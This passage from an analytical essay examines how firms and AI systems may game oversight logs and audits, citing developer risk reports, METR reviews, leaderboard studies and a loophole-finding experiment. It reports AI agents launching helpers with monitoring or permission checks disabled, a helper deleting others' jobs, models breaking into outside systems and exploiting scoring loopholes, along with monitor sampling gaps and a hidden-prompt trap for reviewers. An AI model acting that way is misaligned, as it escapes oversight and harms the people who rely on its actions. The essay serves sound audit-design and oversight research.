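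The platforms began publishing audit reports in late 2024. The auditors rated compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. They generally found that platforms met most obligations and failed some. This compares well with Gujarat, where auditors reported nearly every plant as under the legal limit, and it shows that auditors will sometimes report failures by clients who pay them. But without back-checks, nobody can tell how many failures the auditors missed. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though compliance with those duties was most in doubt.

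Several of the duties are vague, such as the requirement that platforms take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks their services create. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but the audit still starts from the platform's interpretation of the law. Edelman described a similar process in which American courts came to accept employers' own procedures as evidence of compliance. After a negative finding, the platform must publish a response explaining how it will fix the problem or why it won't.

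In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, charging X €120 million partly because paid "verified" badges misled users about who was behind an account. The fine did not depend on these audits. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared.

### Fifty human reviews for 100,000 flags

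No law sets how much of an AI agent's work people at the company that built it must read, but the largest developers have released some figures. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues take these numbers from two Anthropic publications, the *Risk Report* (2026) and an Anthropic Institute report on the pace of AI development.

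People read one flag in 2,000. Software first filters out likely false alarms, and AI models summarize the rest for reviewers. If the filters wrongly discard a serious case, the reviewers will probably never know. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person.

Reading a random sample of discarded flags would help, but a small sample could still miss many serious cases. Suppose staff read 50 a week for 13 weeks and found nothing serious among the 650. They could then be 95% confident that less than about 0.46% of discarded flags were serious. At 100,000 flags a week, there could still be up to about 460 serious cases every week.

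The monitors don't check all internal traffic either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, lists the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors check.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
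| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic where its monitor checked a 0.2% sample of transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026) that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the company's coding agent runs went on to further review. For Anthropic, they estimate that people read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. These estimates count different things, so the gap of at least tenfold doesn't show that OpenAI is more thorough. OpenAI's figure covers coding agents and counts runs that the monitor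 escalated, while Anthropic's covers its most-used internal platform and counts transcripts that people read. An agent that hands work to ten helpers might also leave one record at one company and eleven at another.

OpenAI adds that its monitor caught every case employees had reported independently, which is reassuring only if employees notice more than the obvious cases.

### The developers' side

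If a person needs five minutes per transcript, reviewing 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would occupy about 200 full-time staff. Pistillo and colleagues' estimates imply at least 50 million transcripts a week in total, which would take over 100,000 people to read. Automated monitoring should therefore be compared with the realistic alternative, which is leaving most transcripts unreviewed.

AI can also search old records on a scale that people can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 481 million transcripts after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe.

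An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Preparing evidence for outside review can evidently expose gaps before the review begins.

The developers also disclosed much of this voluntarily. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months under its own policy. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company is adding more frequent reports because it believes in being transparent about what its models do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with volunteering alarming facts but rejects several of its arguments about risk. Publishing a figure like 50 reviews for 100,000 flags is some evidence of candor, because it makes a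 company look bad. Still, Pistillo and colleagues object that companies disclose such information sporadically and that each uses its own measures. If a regulator punished the first company to publish a low number, other companies might also publish fewer numbers.

### Missing records without a motive

Some disclosed failures would look suspicious to an auditor who had only the log. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting that turned off Anthropic's filters for biological weapons in contractors' traffic also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Constantin (2026) gives the scale in the headline of *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who counted flags in this traffic would have found a clean record for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found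 no evidence of worrying misuse. A firm that wanted a clean record might choose such a setting, but this one seems to have been a mistake, and Anthropic reported it.

In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers with their permission checks turned off, and one helper deleted many other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

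AI agents can also create gaps in the logs. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its agents launched other agents with monitoring disabled. Neither the theory nor the evidence from public services covers this case, because records such as hospital waiting lists can't disable their own audit trails. An auditor who finds a gap in an AI company's log therefore has to ask whether managers, staff or the AI system created it.

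Anthropic has closed some of the gaps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check for test environments. When a model aggressively tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models acting against what people intend. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the monitoring system or its raw records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.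 After Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of the methodology but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A regulator who recorded only that conclusion would credit the company's oversight for something METR mostly attributed to the models' limits. That reason for low risk will weaken as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

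METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had left out of the public version. Anthropic acknowledges in that version that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring but, as ai.rud.is notes, withholds the details to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is a good reason, since publishing the methods might teach a future model to use them, but the omission also means that outsiders who read only the public version will tend to overrate the monitoring. One of METR's staff had also spent three weeks attacking the system earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

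METR had much better access for a later project on how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. But the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety work, but that this check was dropped partway through.

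Anthropic chose METR, much as a plant in Gujarat chose its auditor. Unlike the plant, Anthropic did not pay for the longer assessment, though it gave METR free use of its models. METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

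This record is much better than that of Gujarat's paid auditors. METR still depends on the companies it reviews for access, and it acknowledges that several AI companies have given it access and free model use. A company that disliked a review could offer less of either next time without breaking any rule. Nobody has independently repeated METR's work, so readers can judge its accuracy only by METR's reputation and reasoning.

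### Leaderboards and the best of 27 versions

The clearest evidence that AI companies optimize a published measure comes from model rankings, where a high place attracts customers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

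Any such result is partly luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Trying many versions and keeping the best is also an ordinary way to build a better product, so the private tests alone don't prove gaming.

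In another experiment, training a model on more data from the Arena raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles the Arena, but did not improve its score on a separate test of general knowledge. A company that receives a lot of Arena data can therefore raise its ranking without making its model more knowledgeable.

The Arena's operators disputed the study. They said their policy on private testing was public and open to all developers, and that a released model's score rests on new votes, which would remove the effect of luck. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. However, new votes would not correct for a company tuning a version to please Arena visitors. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had optimized for conversation and labeled as experimental in its announcement. That version took second place. When the Arena later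 added the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

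## Gaming to expect in AI oversight logs, and how auditors could detect it

Past gaming in public services supports fairly specific predictions about how organizations will game AI oversight logs. Each prediction assumes that an auditor rewards the figure being gamed, for example by passing offices whose reviews last at least four minutes.

### Eight predictions

In the table, high confidence means at least a roughly 80% chance that, within three years, auditors who looked properly would find the pattern in at least one in ten firms. Medium confidence means a 50% to 80% chance. These probabilities are judgments based on the historical record. There is little field data to calculate them from because, according to *LAAF*, independent evaluations of human oversight have mostly used simulated conditions.

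| Pattern | Precedent | Likely form in AI oversight | Visible sign | Audit design | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review times just above a minimum | Ambulance times at eight minutes | Software disables "approve" for four minutes | Many reviews at 4:01, few at 3:50 | Blind planted errors instead of a minimum time | High: a timer is legal and almost free |
| Override quotas met with trivial changes | Hospital trolleys relabeled as beds | Reviewers reword letters or change minor fields | Overrides bunch at month's end and rarely alter the outcome | Decide a sample of overrides again | Medium: the precedent is loose, and few auditors set a quota yet |
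| Hard cases moved outside the logged category | Surgeons declining very ill patients | Difficult claims go to a queue or tool without a log | Logged cases get easier, but incoming ones don't | Count errors in all cases, starting from an intake list | High: it happened in several services and needs no false entry |
| Exemptions | Nurses' "exempt days" | "Low-risk" and "urgent" labels spread | The exempt share grows while the review rate stays at 100% | Divide by all outputs, and have outsiders approve labels | High: managers control the labels and can justify each one |
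| Entries completed later | Answer sheets changed after Chicago's exams | Staff or an AI agent fill gaps before an audit | Bursts of edits before the auditor arrives | Daily copies held outside the firm | Medium: it is easy, but time stamps expose it |
| Care concentrated on cases likely to be sampled | Cleaner air on monitoring days | Better review in audited weeks or claim types | Review times rise on the auditor's schedule | Secret random choice of past cases | High if firms can predict the sample, otherwise low |
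| Flags closed without a fix | Crimes that police wrongly cancelled | Staff mark alerts "resolved" and change nothing | The same alert returns | Retest a sample of closed flags | Medium: the precedents include many honest mistakes |
| Standard or AI-written reasons | Identical answers in Chicago classrooms, a loose match | A model drafts the reason and the reviewer accepts it | Repeated wording, or no facts beyond the AI's summary | Planted mistakes in the drafts | High: the tools are cheap and already common |

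The visible signs will mostly catch careless firms. An office can remove the cluster at 4:01 by adding a random delay of up to three minutes to its four-minute timer. Software that checks logs for completeness won't catch this either. The tool in *ComplianceAtlas* flags logs that staff keep by hand, logs that cover only a sample of cases and logs that don't identify the version of the AI system. Those faults are worth finding, but an office that fakes its reviews with software can easily avoid them.

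Hard cases may also go unrecorded without any manager planning it. A caseworker who pastes a confusing claim into a chatbot on their own phone creates no log entry. Janssen argues for logs that record more about each decision, but acknowledges that better records don't help where nothing is recorded. An auditor therefore needs a list of the claims that arrived, just as police inspectors needed the log of what the public had reported.

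The time limit in a record-keeping drill is less useful for detecting late entries than it used to be. The Regulatory Review's essay on proof drills suggests 72 hours, which is enough time for a language model to draft missing reasons for the entire log. A copy of the log sent outside the firm on the day of the decision is much better evidence that the reasons were recorded at the time.

A rejection in the log does not prove that the action was stopped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a gate that asks a person for a decision from a mechanical gate, which blocks the action until some condition holds. Without a mechanical gate, an agent can still make a change that a reviewer rejected. An auditor can check for this by comparing the rejected actions with the records of the system where they would have taken effect. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly want firms to check afterward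 whether reviewers could change outcomes.

### A clean log with a 15% catch rate

Suppose a firm's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month. According to the log, a person reviewed every one and overrode 300, or 3%. Every entry has a time, a name and a reason, so an auditor who reads only the log would find nothing to object to.

A better-funded auditor takes two more measurements. Outsiders decide 500 randomly chosen cases again and find that the AI was wrong in 20, an error rate of 4%, or about 400 errors a month. The auditor also plants 200 errors in the ordinary queue, disguised as real cases, and reviewers catch 30 of them, a catch rate of 15%, give or take about 5 points.

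If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, they correct about 60 a month and let 340 through. The log contains 300 overrides, so the other 240 changed outputs that were already correct.

The harm depends on what those 240 changes were. If reviewers only reworded some letters, the firm sends out 340 wrong decisions a month. If they reversed correct decisions, it sends out 580, which is 180 more than with no review. Some reviewers were probably reading the cases, because overriding 300 at random would have corrected only about 12 errors.

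Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, because a reviewer who never overrides an imperfect system isn't reviewing. The comparison would expose a firm with no overrides, but this firm's 3% override rate looks reasonable beside a 4% error rate. The log would have looked the same if every override had corrected an error, in which case reviewers would have caught 75% of the errors.

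With a sample of 500, the true number of AI errors could be anywhere from about 230 to 570 a month. But even with 570 errors and a catch rate of 20%, reviewers would have corrected only 114, so 186 of the 300 overrides would still have changed correct outputs.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the planted errors resemble the real ones. The auditor can check this by deciding 100 of the overrides again. If the 15% figure is right, about 20 of them should have corrected a real error. If 60 did, reviewers are correcting about 180 errors a month, or 45% of the total, and the planted errors were harder to catch than the real ones. The firm would then deserve a better score, but still not a good one.

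A firm with an override quota could also have its AI system make a few obvious errors. Reviewers would correct them, which would raise both the override rate and the share of overrides that were justified. To detect this, an auditor would have to check what kinds of errors reviewers catch and whether the system made those errors before the quota began.

### AI-written reasons

If staff spend two minutes writing a reason for each of 10,000 decisions, the work takes 333 hours. That effort gave written reasons some value as evidence, because inventing a convincing one took nearly as long as writing an honest one. A language model can now draft all 10,000 for very little money.

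*Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, treats falling compliance costs as a benefit. It proposes that some regulations take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. This makes sense for a duty such as filing technical documents. But auditors read the reason recorded in an oversight log as a sign that somebody thought about the case, and it no longer shows that if it was generated automatically.

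Academic peer review provides evidence of how people behave when a model can write their reasons. Some reviewers for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, worked under a rule that banned language models. All of them had either chosen that rule or said they were happy with it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers tested compliance. They added an instruction to each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

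The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and the organizers checked each case by hand. The rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI. The trick was also public for most of the review period, and it caught mainly people who gave a model the whole PDF and pasted in the answer. It did not measure how carefully people reviewed, since somebody who read the paper closely and then had a model write up the review would also have broken the rule. Agarwal and colleagues make no judgment about the quality of the reviews.

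The hidden instruction would work poorly in a benefit office, because the firm controls the model that drafts the reasons and could strip out invisible text, and because many firms will allow AI drafting anyway. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has an approach that suits auditors better. It uses AI detectors only to sort reviews for closer inspection, and it holds reviewers responsible for false claims and invented references, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

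An auditor could go further and plant mistakes in the drafts. In 100 claims, the drafted reason might cite a payslip from the wrong month. If caseworkers sign 80 of these without a correction, the written reasons in that office are weak evidence of what anybody read. The recommendation can still be correct in every test case, so the auditor doesn't have to risk a wrong refusal.

Grading reasons by how convincing they sound would make matters worse. According to *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), judges have sometimes preferred models' explanations to those written by crowdworkers. But a plausible explanation may not reflect what produced the decision, whether it comes from a model or a person. In experiments that secretly switched the result of a choice, participants gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators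 justify decisions in their own words. This may well make some operators think harder, but auditors can't treat the justifications as proof of how the operators decided.

Repeated text is a more useful warning, at least for now. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) reports allegations by anonymous former customers of Delve, a startup that automates compliance work. They say that 493 of 494 security audit reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations, which remain unproven, and Chio runs a vendor-assessment company. If the allegations are true, a customer who read only its own report could not have seen the copying. An auditor should therefore compare the logged reasons across cases, reviewers and firms. But a model can easily word every reason differently, so a lack of repetition will soon be weak evidence that the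 reviews were genuine.

### How AI firms differ from hospitals and police forces

The most serious objection to these predictions is that they are based on organizations unlike AI firms. Clerks in Phoenix typed in the dates themselves, whereas software writes most of an AI oversight log. An auditor can also analyze every entry instead of a sample, and can link entries to document servers, email systems and login records. A hospital manager in 2003 could reasonably hope that nobody would ever plot the waiting times, but an AI firm should expect an auditor to plot its log data in an afternoon.

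This difference should make crude falsification rarer, but it matters much less for legal rearrangements such as timers and exemptions, because those leave accurate log entries. Automatic air monitors in China likewise made falsification harder but did not end gaming.

Private firms also face lawsuits and can lose customers, which English hospitals mostly didn't have to worry about. Liability should discourage a firm from ignoring errors that harm people who can sue, but how much depends partly on how willing the government is to enforce the law. The count in *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) comes from the advocacy group Public Citizen and includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements. Private lawsuits and European regulators can make up for some of the lost enforcement, but a firm in late 2026 has some reason to think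 its risk of facing a federal case has fallen.

Customers are a weaker restraint than they appear, because the person harmed by a wrong decision is often not the customer. A job applicant doesn't choose the screening software, and a benefit claimant can't take their claim to a competitor. The employer or agency that buys the system may want good review or only a certificate for its own auditors. Chio describes software buyers who demand a security report and move on once they have it.

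In one respect, AI firms have more room for gaming than hospitals did. A hospital could alter its waiting list, but a survey of patients could contradict it. An AI firm may control the system, the reviewer's screen, the timer, the exemption rules and the log that records them all. It can change any of these in a software update without asking caseworkers to lie, so fewer people know about the gaming and can report it. Outside evidence still exists, such as claimants' letters and appeals, but auditors have to collect it themselves.

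The analogy seems strong for patterns that need no false entries and weaker for fabrication, so the table lists high confidence for exemptions and only medium confidence for entries completed later.

### An experiment with AI and regulatory loopholes

Managers who gamed public-service targets relied on local knowledge they had built up over years. AI models may shorten that process by searching the rules for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested this in 72 simulated rule environments. They based 32 on real regulations in areas such as finance and healthcare, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were invented institutions with a planted loophole, and the last 20 put the same institutions in fictional worlds.

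In each environment, a language model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model worked out the plan's actions and the score they would earn, and training rewarded the plans that scored well. When a plan exploited a loophole, the software added a rule to close it, and the first model tried again.

One environment rewarded a traveler for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan was to book a longer trip with a connection at the real destination and skip the last flight. The plan allowed only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and avoided using a frequent-flyer account, which the airline could punish. It matched nine of the ten loopholes that airlines had moved to close.

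Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that later amendments closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of those amendments. The untrained model found 54% when it made the same number of attempts in one batch, and it did better than the trained model in the fictional worlds (61% against 52%). The untrained model's results are more worrying for auditors, because a firm could skip training, ask an ordinary model for many ways to raise an audit score, and keep the best. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to maximize a score.

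Raising the scoring system's penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on the total number the model found, probably because a plan that stays within the rules seldom triggers a penalty. Similarly, a larger fine can make falsifying logs with the overnight script too risky, but it doesn't deter organizations from using an exemption that the rules allow. If regulators raise fines without changing their measures, gaming will probably shift from false entries to legal rearrangements.

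Closing loopholes one at a time also had limits. When Liu and colleagues extended five runs from 10 rounds to 100, scores leveled off early but the model kept finding loopholes. Some later plans used the same trick, changed just enough to satisfy the wording of the new rule. A regulator who answers the four-minute timer with a rule requiring reviewers to scroll through the document should expect similar workarounds. When asked to criticize its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

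The experiment shows that a model can find such strategies in a simulation, where no real regulator, court or employee could object to a plan. It did not measure how often firms will use them. A model judged whether each plan matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 checked cases. The loopholes in the real regulations were public knowledge, so the models may have read about them during training. Such prior knowledge can't explain the results in the invented settings, where the models still found about half of the loopholes. The researchers tested only freely downloadable models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. They did not test defenses such as human expert review or monitoring after a rule takes effect.

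Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators run a draft rule through the same kind of search before it takes effect and have human experts check the results. An audit body could ask a model for a hundred ways to pass its draft audit without improving review, then rewrite the measures that are easiest to game. *Automated Compliance* also argues that firms' automation works best when regulators responsibly automate their own oversight.

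### The case that logs will do more good than harm

Some people who accept all eight predictions will still expect mandatory logs to improve AI oversight. Their forecast has good support.

Logs should deter the worst conduct. Without a log, an office can let an AI system refuse claims that nobody reviews, then later say that somebody reviewed them. An office that must keep a log has to either involve a person or fabricate entries, and fabrication requires accomplices and leaves traces. A prosecutor can also prove more easily that a logged review never happened than that a review was careless.

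Even an unflattering or incomplete log gives investigators somewhere to start. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an AI agent for a small licensed firm with and without various controls. In runs without controls, the agent compiled a list that included 219 people it was not supposed to contact, then removed them from it. The only trace was a transcript that nobody had kept. Adding a log did not change the agent's behavior, but it let the firm show a regulator what the agent had done, including the times it had refused an improper request. The test can't show whether people review more carefully when they know a log exists, because an AI agent, unlike a human reviewer, has no job to lose.

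Courts and whistleblowers can use such records too. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that people are using AI to search public data for violations of the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government. This has led to a surge in complaints, some potentially false. Outsiders can't search most oversight logs this way because the logs are private. But an employee who suspects empty reviews could point an investigator to the relevant entries, and a judge could order the firm to produce them.

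Finally, review may improve even while firms game part of the log, just as waiting times in England improved despite gaming. If the firm with the 15% catch rate had caught only 10% of errors before the audits began, it would now be correcting 20 more errors a month despite the trivial overrides.

The Regulatory Review's *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* (2026) discusses a similar kind of record. Investigators have sometimes found serious failures at organizations whose records showed that staff had completed all the required training, but regulators could check much less without those records. The essay sensibly recommends reading existing records more carefully instead of adding paperwork.

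The two forecasts are partly compatible, since logs can attract gaming and still improve review. They differ on which effect will be larger, and the evidence so far doesn't settle this. The case for deterrence is strongest for fabricated reviews, which a log makes riskier, and weakest for exemptions and timers, which a log may encourage.

### Observations that would settle the predictions

Someone has to measure the quality of review before audits start to tell whether audits improved it. The AI Act's main duties for sensitive uses begin in December 2027, so regulators have about a year to run blind tests at a few dozen willing firms. Firms that volunteer will probably be better at review than average, but changes in their catch rates would still be informative.

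| Pattern | Would support the prediction | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Times just above a minimum | A cluster appears after auditors announce the minimum, and catch rates stay flat | Longer reviews come with higher catch rates |
| Trivial overrides | Firms' override rates converge although their systems' error rates differ | Override rates follow error rates, and most overrides correct real errors |
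| Hard cases moved | Unlogged queues grow after audits begin and have more errors | The mix of logged cases matches the mix of arrivals |
| Exemptions | The exempt share doubles within two years without a change in the claims | The share stays stable, and exempt cases really do contain fewer errors |
| Late entries | Outside copies differ from the log that the auditor receives | Copies match at nearly every firm |
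| Care for sampled cases | Blind catch rates are higher in the weeks or claim types that auditors announce | Catch rates are the same everywhere |
| Flags without a fix | Retests reproduce the problem in a fifth or more of closed flags | Retests rarely find it |
| AI-written reasons | Reasons get longer and more specific, but reviewers sign most drafts with planted mistakes | Reviewers correct most of those mistakes |

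Auditors can refute a prediction only by using these methods. A report of no gaming based on logs alone is weak evidence, just as New York's two complaints in two years were weak evidence about its hiring tools.

Auditors can test the more hopeful forecast by comparing later blind catch rates with their 2027 level. If the rates rise well above that level even while some firms run timers and spread exemptions, the logs were worth having despite the gaming. If log scores climb but catch rates don't, auditors should stop rewarding those scores. A regulator could learn more by phasing in the audits in random order and comparing audited firms with those still waiting, to estimate what would have happened without the audits.
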